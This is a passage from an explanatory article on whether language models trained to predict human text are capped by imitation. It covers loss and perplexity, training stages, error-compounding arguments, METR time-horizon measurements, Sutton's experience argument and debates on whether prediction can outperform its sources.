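# Are language models limited by learning from human text, and will economic pressure take AI further?

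## What does it mean to say that a language model imitates people?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Some researchers conclude that the result is essentially an imitator, and that imitation can take a system only so far before developers need another way of training. Others reply that good prediction requires more than mimicry, or that developers have already moved past pure prediction. Much of the disagreement arises because both sides use the words "imitate" and "limit" loosely.

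### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and they include common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. Every model has a fixed list of tokens. The model card for OpenAI's two *gpt-oss* models, which anyone can download, reports a list of 201,088 tokens and a training text of trillions of tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes a score for every token on its list and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

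Training applies the same computation to text that already has a continuation. At each position the training procedure looks up the probability that the model gave to the token the author actually wrote, and takes its negative logarithm. The average over all positions is the log-perplexity, or loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens to predict, and $p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token $x_t$, given the tokens before it. Suppose a text begins "She opened the" and continues "door to the", and the model gave those last three tokens the following probabilities.

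| Actual next token | Probability | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|
| door | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| to | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The logarithms sum to 2.303, so the loss is about 0.77. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among slightly more than two equally likely tokens. The perplexity can also be found by multiplying the three probabilities, which gives 0.1, and taking the cube root of 1/0.1. More than half of the loss came from "to", and the training procedure now shifts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that "to" would get a somewhat higher probability in that position next time. It then moves on to more text. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are hard to compare between models that cut text into tokens differently.

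A language model is trained to imitate people in the fairly exact sense that its average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often writers continue a text in each possible way. Even then, the loss on ordinary prose is not zero, because people could have continued most sentences in several ways. The target is what the author wrote, whether or not the author was right. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include "The square root of 4 is 2", from which a model can learn some arithmetic, and "The professor said that he", from which it can learn to assume that professors are men. Training treats the two alike, and nothing in it enforces truth. The loss also doesn't measure success at a task, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, although he finds that it tracks people's impressions of a model's capability surprisingly well.

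Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. They record an expert, then train a system to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded situation. For a language model, the situation is the preceding text and the action is the next token. The parallel includes teacher forcing, which means that during training the model always continues from the author's real words, even where its own guess was different. "Imitation" describes the target of the training, not what a network has to compute to predict well. To predict the next move in a record of a chess game, for example, a model might need to know a good deal about chess.

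### The stages of training

Training a model to predict text on this scale is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues documents fluently but follows instructions unreliably. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, warned against expecting too much of a model trained only to predict the next word. Developers therefore train the base model further, in stages that differ in how much they teach it to imitate people.

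Supervised fine-tuning is a shorter course of training on chosen examples, each pairing an instruction with the kind of reply the developer wants. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes this stage as "no different from pre-training", because the model again learns to predict the next token. So it is imitation too, though the examples need not come from people. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Microsoft AI (2026) avoided this with its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on the principle that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited".

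In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same prompt, a person marks the better one, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. Nobody supplies an ideal answer to copy, but imitation still influences this stage. Wulfmeier and colleagues, in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), attribute this influence to the answers being compared, which come from a model that learned by imitation, and to the training objective, which typically discourages the model from drifting far from its fine-tuned version. Human judgment also sets the standard, so training does not reward an improvement that no rater can recognise.

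Training with verifiable rewards also removes the human rater. The model works through a mathematics problem or writes a program, software checks the final answer or runs the tests, and the result determines the reward. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but a correct solution that nobody has written down earns as much reward as the textbook one. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2025) dates pretraining from about 2020, supervised fine-tuning and human feedback from about 2022, and verifiable rewards as a major new stage from 2025. He describes the two stages from 2022 as using relatively little computation. Verifiable rewards allowed much longer training, and they added so much capability for the money that developers spent computing power on them that had been meant for pretraining.

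Current models are therefore the product of several kinds of training. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Karpathy likewise describes models as shaped by pressure to imitate humanity's text, collect rewards on mathematics puzzles and win votes from human users. How much each kind of training contributes is harder to say. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages help it access that knowledge, which would mean that most of what a model knows comes from imitation. The researcher Nathan Lambert gives the last stage a somewhat larger role. In the RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, he says that it makes a model better at checkable questions and that the improvement can carry over into more complex work as an agent. Both accounts are practitioners' summaries, not measurements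 of what a model would lose without a given stage.

### A ceiling, a plateau and a missing ability

"Limit" covers at least three claims, and arguments about language models slide easily from one to another.

A ceiling is a level of ability that a training method cannot pass, however far developers scale it. People in this debate who propose a ceiling usually put it at human level, claiming that a system that learns by copying people can never do better than the people it copies. One clear case of an imitator outperforming everyone in its training data would refute that as a general rule.

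A plateau is a period when progress slows and more effort with the same method brings little further gain. It can occur well below human level or far above it, and it may end. Evidence for or against a plateau comes from the record of successive models. Raschka, for instance, takes the loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 as support for his view that pretraining has not reached a plateau.

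Language models might also continue to lack a particular ability while their other abilities improve. High or rising test scores are evidence against this only if the tests require that ability.

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of AI designs that resemble the brain. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes (2023) called himself an "LLM plateau-ist", meaning someone who expects language models to level off before they become transformative AI, or AI that would radically change the world. In June 2026 he added a note at the top of the post saying that he basically stood by it but regretted the word "plateau". He wrote that chess engines show no sign of levelling off, yet nobody expects one to take over the world. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, from 2024, which easily beats Stockfish 16, from 2023. He now thinks he should have described a school of thought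 on which language models might or might not keep improving at some things but "will definitely always be bad at other things", and can't become transformative without those other things.

Stockfish is a good example because only one of the three claims, the permanent gap, is true of it. It plays chess far better than any human, so it has not hit a human ceiling, and each version beats the last, so it has not reached a plateau. But it cannot write a letter. Stockfish is not a language model, and its narrowness is no evidence that language models are similarly narrow. The example shows only that a system can improve steadily and still have a permanent gap.

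Byrnes allows that "plateau" would fit in one sense, since chess engines would level off at 50% on a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia. A combined benchmark score can therefore go flat while the system is still improving at half of what the test covers, once the easy points in that half have run out. If the test's designers happen to leave out the sports trivia, the score climbs towards 100% and hides the engines' weakness at trivia.

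The corrected claim is harder to test. Continued progress refutes a forecast of a plateau, but a forecast of a permanent gap can survive almost any amount of progress unless the sceptic has named the missing ability in advance. The June note names none, though Byrnes (2026) had named continual learning in March, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) describes continual learning as a system's ability "to keep improving throughout its existence". Most present AI systems do not have it built in, so by default nothing that a user explains in one conversation carries over to the next. Byrnes means something more demanding than memory, namely the lasting acquisition of whole new ways of thinking. His example is a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert in some field over twenty years. No set of notes handed to the 15-year-old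 would substitute for those years. He also warns readers not to take the post as saying that language models are dumb, or that they cannot possibly scale to superintelligence.

Other sceptics had kept the claims separate from the start. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Thane Ruthenis declined to say that pretraining would "plateau" and expected progress to continue, but he predicted that no known line of advance would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people in every area. Falling losses or rising scores do not contradict that forecast.

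### Which systems the evidence is about

A second ambiguity is which systems the limit applies to. "Systems that only predict human text have a ceiling" is a claim about base models and other pure imitators, and the way to test it is to study systems that have had no other training. Today's commercial models are unsuitable because they are also trained with reinforcement learning. For example, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. That is strong evidence about what the two kinds of training achieve together, but very weak evidence about prediction alone, since the score does not separate what pretraining contributed from what reinforcement learning did. It is as common to make the reverse mistake and assume that if a base model fails at something, the finished product built on it will fail too.

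Byrnes's forecast covers language models trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning, so experiments on pure predictors can support it only indirectly. In the discussion under his 2023 post, he said he believed that reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous levels of capability, and that learning from human feedback did not count because it was only a fine-tuning step. Someone could have read that as a prediction about models with little reinforcement learning, which would have become outdated when training with verifiable rewards arrived in 2025. But by 2026 he regarded verifiable rewards as part of what anyone means by a language model, and he still expected the gap to remain.

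In a comment on the same post, a reader distinguishes three views. The first is that scaling up the present setup will never produce AGI. The second is that the training objective is the obstacle, and that a transformer (the network design behind most current language models) could get there if developers trained it on something other than predicting text. The third is that the transformer itself is the obstacle. Almost any change to the setup could satisfy someone who holds the first view, while someone who holds the third would want a different network.

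For the question of whether developers need a new training method, a method counts as new if it changes the objective, so that the weights are no longer adjusted to match recorded text, or the timing, so that the weights keep changing while the system is in use. A larger network, more data or more examples of expert answers do not make a method new. Neither does a longer context window, which lets a model read more text at once, or a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, because both leave the weights unchanged.

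By this test, both kinds of reinforcement learning are new relative to pretraining, so anyone who says only that pure prediction is not enough can point to them as the remedy. Answering a sceptic who already includes them in the recipe would require something further, such as a system that keeps rewriting its own weights as it works. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) proposes a method that is harder to classify. A model reasons before it predicts the next segment of ordinary text, and is rewarded when its prediction agrees with the actual text. The model produces the reasoning itself rather than copying it from people, but its predictions are still judged against human writing. Success with this method would therefore support prediction as a training goal, but would not show that a system had moved beyond learning from human text.

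## Why might learning by imitation limit what a system can do?

There are three arguments that imitation limits what a system can do, which people often treat as one. First, a perfect imitator would only equal the people it copies. Second, an imperfect imitator makes small mistakes, which might build up over a long task until the system can't recover. Third, a system that only copies gets no feedback on whether its actions worked. These arguments have different premises, so evidence against one doesn't necessarily weaken the others.

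### A perfect predictor would match its authors

Take a single position in a text. Let $p(x)$ be the share of human writers who would continue with the token $x$, and let $q(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to it. The model's average loss at that position, also known as its cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

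The entropy depends only on how varied the writers are, so training cannot change it. The divergence is never negative, and the loss is therefore lowest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the model's probabilities equal the writers' shares for every token. Text drawn at random from such a model would be statistically the same as human text and would contain insights and blunders as often as human text does.

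Under this formula, a more accurate model can have a higher loss. Suppose 70% of the people who answer a question in writing get it right and the other 30% make the same mistake. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 has a loss of about 0.61, all of which is entropy. A model that gives it 0.99 is far more accurate, but its loss is about 1.39, because the loss is large each time the recorded answer is the wrong one. Training on this data would push the second model towards the first.

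In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent standard. But they argue that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability across many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies are not in the existing data.

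The argument also has a formal version for whole sequences of actions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning with the log loss, which language models also use, amounts to estimating the probability of every possible run of the expert's behaviour. With enough demonstrations, the estimate converges on the true probabilities, provided the network can represent the expert. This holds even if the expert performs badly. They use the result to limit how far the imitator falls short of the expert, but it also means that an imitator that has converged can't outperform the expert, because two systems that produce the same runs with the same probabilities earn the same average score on any test.

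The theorem is valid, but it applies only when answers are drawn at random. In the example above, a program that always took the model's most probable answer would be right every time, although only 70% of the writers were. On a question that most people get wrong, the same rule would do worse than the writers. The share of writers giving each answer also depends on the preceding text. After several pages by a leading mathematician, the target is how that mathematician would continue, so the relevant human level is the best that the context can elicit, not the average. The loss sets no target for contexts that never occur in the training text, where a model's behaviour depends on how it generalises. Some researchers also argue that predicting many people takes more ability than any one of them has. The theorem therefore allows an imitator to outperform its sources, but whether any does has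 to be tested by experiment.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Roboticists have long known that small errors in imitation can have large effects. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a system will meet the same kinds of situations in use as in training. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that a system that acts breaks this assumption, because its actions determine what it meets next. One of their test problems was a racing video game. A skilled driver rarely drifts to the edge of the track, so recordings of skilled driving contain few examples of how to steer back from there. A learner that makes one slightly wrong turn can therefore end up in a situation for which it has no examples to copy.

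Let $e$ be the chance that a learner imitating an expert departs from the expert's action at a given step, measured in situations the expert would reach, and let each bad step cost at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $eT^2$. One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected total would be 0.1. Doubling the length of the task raises the bound to 40, but would raise that expected total only to 0.2.

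The bound describes the worst case, but mistakes can also compound in sequence prediction. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a system learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, then has to run on its own outputs. The paper's formula for the example describes a task where one slip makes every later output wrong until another slip happens to undo it. At the same error rate and length, the formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, nearly fifty times the 0.1 expected if errors simply added up. Language models face the same change of conditions, because teacher forcing ends with training and they must then continue from their own words.

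Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner first trains on the expert's recordings. It then tries the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains again on the original data and the new labels together, and the cycle repeats, so the training data comes to include the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. After enough rounds, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most about $uTe$, where $e$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can correct a mistake in a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra penalty grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If a mistake is irreparable,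 $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before.

DAgger's drawback is that it needs an expert available throughout training. For a language model, people would have to read passages the model had got wrong and write the right continuation for each. Reinforcement learning gets part of the same benefit with less human work, because it also trains the model on its own output, but with a score instead of an expert's correction.

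Foster and colleagues later found that the quadratic penalty is less general than it looked. Earlier analyses counted disagreements with the expert one step at a time. With the log loss, it is possible to limit the chance that the imitator departs from the expert *anywhere* in a run. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the shortfall is at most

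$$\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate behaviours the learner chooses among. The length of the task does not appear. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step earns a reward, the number needed grows with the length, but not with its square. This does not contradict the older inequality, because an imitator whose error rate really is 0.001 can still lose 10 over a hundred steps. What changes is how low an error rate a learner can expect to reach from a given number of demonstrations.

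Language models meet one condition of this result, because the same network chooses the action at every step. It is doubtful that they meet a second, that the network can represent the expert, because writers draw on experiments, conversations and discarded drafts that never reach the page. They plainly fail a third, since human writers do not always continue a text in the same way. For such variable experts, Foster and colleagues proved that when every step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations must, in the worst case, grow with the square of the length, and that even having the expert available during training does not help in general. When the only reward comes at the end, the number of demonstrations still does not depend on length, but halving the shortfall takes about four times as many. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow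 with the length of the task. In a simplified test on text generation, it was also largely independent of length, though the pattern was less clear.

### LeCun's argument about long answers

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, has made the best-known version of the error argument as applied to language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning they generate each token from the tokens before it. Suppose each token has a chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If these errors are independent and cannot be undone, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, that probability is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for 1,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can manage at the same success rate.

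The reasoning is close to Ross and Bagnell's. At an error rate of 0.001, the chance of at least one error in a hundred steps is nearly 10%, and if one error can spoil all hundred steps, the expected damage is again about 10. In 2023 posts preserved on a Japanese page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training reduces the error rate $e$ but cannot remove the problem, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback does not change this. His proposed solution was a fluent model that is not autoregressive. He was still calling autoregressive models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*. Brown University (2026) reported in April that he considers them essentially a dead end. By then his new company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion to build models that learn from video, sound and scientific data as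 well as text.

Nobody disputes the algebra of the error-compounding argument. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, writes that the dispute is over its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might instead drift back towards the truth. The assumption about recovery matters more. A commenter on *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* argues that a model that writes out its reasoning can put down a wrong answer, go back over it and end with the right one, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer.

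Even a modest ability to correct mistakes can greatly reduce the chance of being in error during long work. Suppose again that a correct line of work goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step, but that a line already in error gets back on course with probability 0.1. The chance of being in error then settles at $0.01/(0.01+0.1)$, about 9%, however long the work continues. Without correction it would be 63% after a hundred steps and close to certainty after a thousand. This result depends on the assumed probability of recovery, the same quantity that decided whether DAgger worked. A failing test or a contradiction can expose a mistake, but a false premise in an essay may go unnoticed to the end, and an agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot get it back by noticing the mistake.

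### How long a task can models complete?

If errors built up as LeCun's formula predicts, the effect would show up in long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures performance on such tasks. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it then fits a curve to estimate each agent's chance of success at each task length. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and agents usually finish several times faster.

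In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a METR researcher gives examples of tasks that take people different amounts of time. Identifying which of several files is likely to contain a password takes a person seconds, and GPT-2 could do it in 2019. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced person a few minutes. Repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its internal table of word representations takes an engineer about eight hours. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem. An agent that could not recover from mistakes ought to do badly at such a task.

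The METR paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributes the rise mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The horizon grew faster after that. In her March 2026 post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra of METR discussed an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

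| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |

By then METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite it introduced in January 2026 would take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026), and it later marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on 20 November and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on coverage of the update, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish work that takes a person about a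 week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

Growth on this scale does not by itself refute the formula. A 40-hour week is about 22 times as long as 110 minutes, and LeCun could answer that the error rate per hour of work has fallen by the same factor. He always accepted that training could lower it. But then we can predict very little from "doomed" unless the error rate has a floor, and the measurements show no sign of one.

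Repeated runs of the same task give more direct evidence against the formula. METR normally runs an agent six times on each task. If failures came from independent slips at a constant rate, a task with an even chance of success would have the same result in all six runs only about 3% of the time. Yet on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks and always failed at another third. Most of its failures seem to have come from something specific to the task that it could not do, rather than from accumulated random slips.

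Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 systems to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes a human. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Under a constant error rate it should rise steeply, because a model that succeeded at 95% of two-minute tasks would succeed at only 46% of thirty-minute ones. Outside that range, longer tasks do get steadily harder, so length matters, but not in the way the constant-error formula requires. Fithian's own conclusion is that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

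In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rise is not an artefact of the timing. The absolute horizons are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of "about a week" could therefore be a couple of days or a couple of weeks.

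The recent models were also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning. They still count against LeCun's argument, which covers anything that generates token by token, but the older figures are better evidence about pure imitation. Rein roughly estimates that the horizon was about 15 minutes in mid-2023, around the time of GPT-4, when training after pretraining was still comparatively light. By then, models trained mostly by imitation had gone from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of several minutes.

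A bigger reservation is that METR's tasks are self-contained, well specified and scored by a program. Agents do worse on messier work, and METR reports that their performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These projections come from a general index of ability, not from horizons METR measured, so the comparison counts more against extrapolating the trend than against METR's data. Still, a gap of that size would be expected if recovery depends on feedback, because an agent doing a coding task can run the program and see it fail, while much ordinary work provides no similar feedback.

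### Learning without consequences

When a program written by a model fails its tests, the model gets information about the result of its own action. No recording of an expert contains that information. Sutton thinks all real learning depends on such information, and he argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models are built without it.

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and says that having a goal is what makes one action better than another. A learner finds out which action is better by acting and seeing what happens. In pretraining, he argues, a model is given only what a person did, with no later feedback on whether it was the right thing to do, so the model has no ground truth. He also says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

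Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal, which can be checked against the actual next token. Sutton answered that it isn't a goal about the world, because the model's predictions don't affect which tokens come next. Patel then proposed that imitation gives a system a good prior, or starting point, for learning from experience. Sutton rejected this too, saying that a prior is an initial guess at the truth, so a system can't have one if nothing counts as the truth.

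Sutton separates words from events too sharply, because much text records what happened. A game record ends with the result, a laboratory report gives the measurement, and a programmer's log shows the error message that followed a command. To predict these well, a model has to predict events. But such records don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Suppose doctors give a certain drug mostly to their sickest patients. In the hospital's files, people who took it die more often, and a model could predict those deaths accurately without being able to predict whether the drug helps. Careful trials answer such questions, and the training text includes their reports, but only for the questions people thought to test, so learning the effect of an untried action requires someone to try it.

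*Welcome to the Era of Experience* proposes a research programme based on this idea. Silver and Sutton want agents that have long streams of experience instead of short, separate conversations, that act in an environment as well as talk, and that are rewarded according to what happens there. They observe that human raters now often judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. A grounded reward could be a heart rate, an exam result or a person's report that a cake tasted good. They extend the point to reasoning. An agent that had learned to think from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one that had learned from the people of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics, but people needed experiments to get from one explanation to the next.

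Their example of the alternative is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, then generated about a hundred million of its own, which were verified by a proof checker. AlphaGo Zero had already gone further by learning Go without any human games. But AlphaProof also supports Patel's side, because a system that never produces a correct proof never earns a reward for one. Without a starting point from which some attempts succeeded, there would have been little to reinforce. In an essay after the interview, Patel argued that imitation and learning from experience are complementary, largely for this reason.

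Training with verifiable rewards has since given language models goals and ground truth in mathematics and programming, so Sutton's description no longer fits how developers train them in those subjects. He partly anticipated this reply when he told Patel that mathematics is a matter of working out what follows from given assumptions, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience. He also objects that a model does not learn from surprises once it is in use, and verifiable rewards do not change that. Byrnes takes this objection further in his argument about lasting learning.

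If the argument from consequences is right, models should be weakest where outcomes are vague or slow to arrive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives some evidence on this from METR's November update. When models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the same article, reinforcement learning is hard to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm.

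The pattern fits Sutton's view, but it also fits other explanations. Good examples of evaluation design are scarce, and much of what METR's staff know about the job is probably not written down, so an imitator would struggle because it had little to imitate. A better test would be to train one model on the real outcomes of such decisions, such as whether each evaluation it designed proved useful, and another on more examples of experts making them. If Sutton is right, the first model should do better.

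## Can a model that predicts people outperform them?

Someone who writes "7387 = 83 × 89" only has to pick two prime numbers and multiply them. A model reading the line from left to right has to predict "83" after "7387 =", which means factoring the number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, used an example of this kind in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) to argue that predicting what a person will write can take more intelligence than writing it. He was answering the view that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

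### Is prediction harder than writing?

Yudkowsky didn't expect GPT models to factor large numbers, but he also gave more ordinary examples. Scientists writing the results section of a paper report what they measured, while a model predicting that section from the methods alone has to work out how the experiment went. Writers may spend days on a passage that a model has to predict with a small, fixed amount of computation for each token. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. An actress who knows a man well enough to play him, including his mistakes, need not be as error-prone as he is.

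*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* makes the same argument with chess. If the training text includes games between two copies of the Stockfish engine, predicting the moves well requires playing about as well as Stockfish, even though a person posted the games. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post added that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If game records named the winner first, a user could tell a good enough predictor that White wins and ask for the moves.

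These examples are consistent with the result that a perfect predictor matches the people whose writing it predicts. The text of a results section depends on how cells or magnets behave, so a perfect predictor would need information that the researchers got only by running the experiment.

Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, agreed in a comment that a model trained on this task would be much smarter than a human in the limit. But he objected that we can't infer much about models that are nowhere near a perfect score from how hard it is to reach one. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in a sense is harder than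 proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random. Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's loss was probably much easier than matching humans at what they do.

Another reader pointed out that human brains also predict what they will see and hear, and that nobody does this perfectly, so "being a human" has no natural top score either. According to a later reviewer, Yudkowsky retreated to a weaker claim in the comments, that human ability is not enough to do the model's task perfectly.

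The weaker claim is correct, and it refutes the argument that human authorship of the training text is enough to limit a model's ability. But it doesn't show how far a real network will get. Lines that list numbers with their prime factors make up a tiny part of any training text, so learning to factor would barely lower the average loss, and a network of limited size can usually lower its loss more by learning something else.

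### What a model can do and what it shows

A model might also have an ability that it doesn't show when it continues human text. In the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (March 2023), Patel asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance. Sutskever suggested asking a sufficiently capable base model what a person of great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but the network might be able to extrapolate from the people whose writing it was trained on.

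This works only if the model has the ability and the question brings it out, and neither is guaranteed. The training text includes many attempts by ordinary authors to imagine a person wiser than everyone who has ever written, but nothing by such a person, so a model could lower its loss by imitating the ordinary authors. Sutskever was describing what prediction might do in principle. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026.

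Christiano's comment proposed a test of where a model's ability comes from. A user can ask the model to predict how a news story will turn out, or ask it to predict a person's step-by-step reasoning about the story. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's intelligence comes from copying the steps of human reasoning. He expected such copying to be the most useful approach for most economically relevant tasks, at least until models came much closer to perfect prediction.

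In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between knowledge and behaviour in Maia-2, a chess model. Given a position and a player's rating, Maia-2 predicts the move a player of that rating would make, mistakes included. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a serious blunder at a low rating and the best move at a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, in the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and the rating setting made almost no difference. When they retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal state into a move, Maia-2 found the best move in 82.8% of positions at ratings below 1200, up from 14.4%.

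The network therefore still contained the relevant knowledge when it was predicting weak moves. But Maia-2 had learned from strong players as well as weak ones, and the researchers chose positions it could already solve when set to a high rating. They showed that imitating a weak player can hide what a model learned from better ones, but not whether a model can gain knowledge that the best players it learned from lacked.

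### Averaging out mistakes

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways a model can outperform everyone it learned from. It can average out individual mistakes, combine knowledge spread across different people, or generalise to questions that none of them could answer.

Averaging depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a program favours likely tokens when it generates text. If the model gives option $i$ a probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program chooses it with probability

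$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

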